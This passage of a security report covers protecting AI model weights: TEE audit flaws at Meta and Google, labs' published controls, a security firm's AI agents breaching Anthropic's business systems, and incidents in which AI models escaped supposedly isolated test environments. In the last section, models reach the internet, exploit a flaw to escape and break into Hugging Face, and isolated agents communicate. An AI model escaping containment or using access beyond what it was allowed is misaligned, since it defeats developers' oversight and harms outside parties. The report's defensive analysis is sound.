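| Google, by NCC Group | 100 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | No fixes confirmed |

### What the high-severity flaws had in common

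Most of the serious flaws that Trail of Bits found were in how Meta used confidential computing, not in the technology itself. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of them.

The virtual machine read a file of settings after the hardware had measured its software. A malicious insider could add a setting to that file that made programs load an extra library, and the attestation would still look correct. The attack on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit used the same Linux feature. Meta fixed the flaw by narrowing the interface. The machine now accepts only a fixed list of settings, and each value can contain at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores.

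The measurement also left out the hardware tables that the BadAML attack exploits. Meta's new boot program compares the tables with an expected hash and includes that hash in the measurement.

The other two flaws were in how WhatsApp checked attestations. The app relied on the version number that the firmware reported, so old firmware with known flaws could report a newer version and be accepted. The attestation also contained nothing specific to the connection, so someone who broke into one TEE could save its attestation and keys and impersonate that TEE indefinitely. Each attestation now includes a random number from the user's device.

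A company protecting weights could make any of these mistakes in its key service. The last one, for example, would let a thief who had once stolen a TEE's private key resend the old attestation, and the key service would then encrypt the weights' key in a form the thief could decrypt.

Hess and colleagues list another high-severity flaw that is even more directly relevant to weights. The servers running the models did not check the GPU's attestation, so they could not verify that they were sending data to a genuine GPU in confidential mode. Meta fixed this flaw too.

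The review also found that the kernel included a driver for a particular network switch that the virtual machine had no apparent reason to use. A malicious host could pretend to plug in such a switch and then send the driver malformed data. Trail of Bits showed Meta how to use an analysis tool to find every driver that accepts input from the host, so that Meta could remove the ones it didn't need.

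According to the introduction to Trail of Bits' 2026 article, Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the detailed results list two of the eight high-severity flaws as only partly fixed. Meta now records the identity of each processor in the service, but it cannot fully establish that nobody tampered with a processor before it was enrolled. Meta also has no fully reproducible build of the virtual machine's image yet. It left eight findings unfixed, all of low or informational severity.

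### What one auditor found and the other missed

Trail of Bits and NCC Group reviewed the same system within a few months of each other, which gives a rare check on how reliable such audits are. At least four problems appear in both reports, but the firms sometimes rated their severity very differently. Trail of Bits rated the unmeasured settings file high because an insider could use it to run code. NCC Group rated it low because the firm mainly considered the network addresses and port numbers in the file. One firm also rated the firmware version check high, while the other rated it low.

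Each firm also reported problems that the other did not. Only Trail of Bits listed the missing GPU check, and only NCC Group listed a flaw that let the host attach extra network cards to the virtual machine. The machine would activate these cards automatically, and data could leave through them. Part of the difference comes from scope and timing, since Meta was still changing the code. Still, a company that hired only one of these firms would have launched its service with at least one significant flaw that the other could find.

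Neither audit tested whether the system could keep weights secret. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that the model writing the summaries was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which anyone can download. Meta kept a second model, which checks the summaries, private, but the auditors judged the system against Meta's promises to users.

### What AI labs have published about their own weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described their protection of weights in much less detail. Their statements also mix targets and research ideas with controls they say are in use.

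Anthropic has given the most specific account of controls in use. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including the limits on outgoing bandwidth, a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights, and a list of approved programs for employees' computers. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The confidential inference design it published with Pattern Labs describes how a company could build such a system and should not be taken as evidence that Anthropic serves its models that way.

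In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to storage holding model weights in its research systems required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time, which removes standing access. It kept that storage off the public internet and allowed outgoing connections only to approved destinations. This description of its controls is now more than two years old. In May 2024, OpenAI had also called, as a research goal, for accelerators that would receive the key to encrypted weights only after attestation.

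The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's, for models with particular dangerous abilities. The highest is SL4, for a model that could fully automate AI research. These levels do not specify which machines hold the weights or what software those machines run. The audit of Private AI Compute describes Google's infrastructure more concretely, but only for one service.

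None of these accounts specifies how much code can read the weights, how many people can change that code, or which operations the weight servers accept. Without these details, outsiders cannot estimate the size of any lab's trusted computing base.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), drawing on reporting by *The Washington Post*, says the flaws were in administrative and sales programs. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

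Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had reached limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, but said they had not compromised its model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. According to the company, its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff blocked the intruders the same day. Anthropic also said Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

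If Anthropic's account is right, a break-in to its business software did not automatically give access to the weights, though it might have at a company where every system trusted every other. Compartmentalisation should produce this result, which supports the decision to keep sales and personnel software away from the machines that run models.

However, the incident is a weak test of the boundary around the weights. The published accounts do not indicate that Cathedral's agents tried to reach them, and the agents had little time. Suppose an observer initially thought good and bad separation equally likely, and suppose such a short intrusion would fail to reach even badly separated weights four times out of five. Learning that the agents did not reach the weights should then raise the observer's confidence in good separation from 50% to only about 56%.

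A thief who compromises software outside the trusted base could also use stolen business data to prepare a second attack. Internal messages can contain passwords or describe how systems connect, and salary records might help the thief choose an employee to bribe.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Other incidents in 2026 involved AI models leaving environments that their developers believed were closed. The Record reports that Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection accidentally left open, and that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents could communicate with one another.

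The incidents happened in test environments and do not show that either company's weights were within reach, but they show that leading AI companies can be wrong about whether a boundary is closed. A smaller trusted base would not have prevented the mistake at Anthropic, because an open connection requires no flaw in a kernel or hypervisor. Preventing it would have required testing every route out, or using hardware that has no such route. The escape at OpenAI better supports the case for small trusted bases, because the models got out by finding a flaw in software meant to contain them.

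### How reliable the evidence is

Public evidence about intrusions is scarce and probably biased. Companies may not notice a skilled thief, and they have reasons to stay quiet about a successful theft. Cathedral sells security, so it gains from a dramatic story. Too few cases are known to calculate how often a well-separated system fails compared with an ordinary one.

The audits are better evidence, because the auditors had access to source code and published their criticisms. But Meta and Google chose the auditors, paid them and agreed on the scope with them. The audits also left out parts of the trusted computing base. Trail of Bits did not examine the firmware and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA, or physical attacks, and NCC Group's review of Meta's system excluded the many outside libraries in the code.

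Differences in scope also make flaw counts a poor way to compare companies. NCC Group found no high-severity flaws at Google, but it did not examine the AMD-based confidential computing platform that Google's system uses. At Meta, at least five of the eight high-severity flaws involved AMD's attestations or the boundary between the host and the protected virtual machine. A similar review of Google's platform might or might not have found similar problems.

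The auditors also had far less time than a serious attacker would. The two reviews of Meta's system took about 180 person-days, including five that Trail of Bits spent checking fixes. RAND's SL4 attackers have 100 people for a year, or roughly 22,000 person-days, more than 100 times as many. Access to the source code made the auditors more efficient, but probably not 100 times more.

A more direct test would give one team of attackers equal time on an ordinary model server and on a version with a small trusted base and a narrow interface. Nobody has published such a comparison for a leading model. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to see the same gap. They ranked better sharing of incident information second by importance and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh. They also ranked specifications for top-level attack tests second by cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's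 authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, although the experts' scores determined the ranking.

### Cost and delay

The only solid figures on how long this work takes are for the audits. NCC Group spent 100 days on Google's system, 85 on the review and 15 on preparing the public summary. At Meta, Trail of Bits delivered its draft report on 4 March 2025 and its second report on the fixes on 30 May, so repairing the main flaws and checking the repairs took about 12 weeks. Meta did this before launch, when a delay could not interrupt a running service.

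Keeping the assurance up to date may take more work than obtaining it. Meta releases a new base image about once a week to pick up the latest kernel fixes. If each release needed even five person-days of outside review, the total would be about 260 person-days a year, more than the two 2025 audits combined.

Like Apple, Meta has also had to build replacements for ordinary maintenance tools, including filtered logs and a remote diagnostic service with a fixed set of functions. Neither company has published what this cost or how much longer its engineers now take to find a fault, and the AI labs have not published equivalent figures for their restrictions on weights.
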